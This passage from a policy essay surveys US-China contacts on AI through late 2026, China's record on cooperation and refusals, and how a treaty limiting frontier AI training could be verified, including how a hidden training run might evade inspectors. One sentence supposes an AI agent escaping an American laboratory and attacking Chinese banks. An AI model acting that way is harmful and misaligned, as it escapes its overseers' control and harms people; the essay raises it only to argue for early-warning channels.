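| Meeting | Outcome on AI | How well established |
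|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | officials exchanged views | both governments described the talks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | agreement to open government talks | the September texts confirm that a dialogue now exists |
| Washington, September 2026 | regular dialogue and incident channel | both governments published nearly the same text |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | human involvement in military decisions | an American minister's account, in two versions |
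| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "guardrails" | Trump's remarks and press reports, with no published terms |

The two governments kept competing throughout. The United States published its new rule on rented chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

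### Chinese offers and refusals

China has offered several times to cooperate on AI. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should use their strengths instead of "guarding against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He proposed working together to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen he again urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

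China has also signed international statements on AI, including the one from Britain's 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit's statement, which the United States refused to sign. China sacrificed very little by signing these statements, because none of them required it to give up models, chips or secrets.

China has been much less forthcoming about its armed forces. It did not endorse the principles for military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, backed in Seoul in September 2024. Two months earlier it had suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over US arms sales to Taiwan. It also has a poor record with hotlines. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident channel will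 be of little use if Beijing refuses to answer it during a dispute.

China offers dialogue and principles, which give it a say in the rules and might help it argue for an end to the chip controls. China tends to refuse when an agreement would limit or expose its armed forces, or when it wants to punish the United States over Taiwan. The United States also refuses some cooperation, and Trump has said he would rather not combine the two countries' AI efforts.

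This matters for step 4 of the survival argument, the claim that China will not slow down. There is no public record of Washington offering Beijing a mutual limit on frontier AI with inspections on both sides. China might refuse such an offer, as it has often refused to discuss the size of its nuclear arsenal, but we cannot infer its answer from its record so far.

### What each side could check

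An agreement to slow down would need a way to detect cheating. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, while people keep the beneficial AI they already have. They make verification central because they assume the governments would not trust each other.

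Verification also determines whether mutual restraint is possible. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. It resembles the game in the previous section, in which an American president needed to be two-thirds sure of Chinese restraint before holding back. Inspections that raised his confidence from 50% to 70% would make restraint his best choice, even though they might still miss some cheating. Inspections would not change the choice of a president who expected to win alone and keep control.

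Large data centres are the easiest to check because satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Chips are harder to count, but only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Washington can ask Nvidia how many it has sold to China, but it knows less about smuggled chips and those that Huawei makes. Beijing can read American companies' financial reports, which show their total spending but not how they divide their chips between research and customers.

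Inspectors would need to enter a data center to find out what its chips are doing. Under one proposed method, a developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training and keep a record of the data used. An inspector would pick one interval at random, repeat that part of the training and check that it produces the next saved copy. This could show that the developer had described its declared training honestly, but it could not detect a training run on undeclared chips.

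About 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, could complete a hidden training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. This assumes that each chip can do about 10^15 operations per second and manages 40% of that in practice. The chips would use roughly 40 megawatts of power and could fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre. A limit at that level would also have stopped very little. Kaplan says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

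The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, a cheat who needed 30,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in three years. Inspectors would then have to look for something the size of a university's computer room. Counting chips can therefore help a good deal with an agreement lasting a few years, but less and less with one meant to last for decades.

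Models are harder to check than computing power. Americans can download and test the open Chinese models, and their government already does. Chinese officials can send questions to some American models but cannot examine their files. Neither side can inspect the other's unreleased models, which are the ones it would most want to know about. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, but Beijing would be unlikely to trust an American evaluator working inside an American company. Each country would need its own inspectors, or inspectors from a third country that both trusted.

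Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked in such cases before. That might be true of a secret, isolated government laboratory, but American companies now use similar chips and models for frontier research and for customers, so an inspector could not easily tell the two apart.

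Letting inspectors in is also risky, because an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory is keeping its promises may learn its methods or where it is vulnerable to sabotage. The leading country will worry more about theft, while its rival may worry that inspectors will discover how far behind it is.

Some agreements need much less inspection. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese banks, both governments would benefit from an early warning, and neither would gain much by staying silent. They could start with such warnings and with exchanges of testing methods, which would also give officials practice in dealing with each other. Limits on training would have to wait for better inspection methods and for leaders willing to admit inspectors. Choussat and Khoja think the main obstacle is the lack of such leaders. Delaney recommends funding verification research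 whether or not one favours deterrence, because without it neither government could choose a verifiable agreement if it later wanted one.
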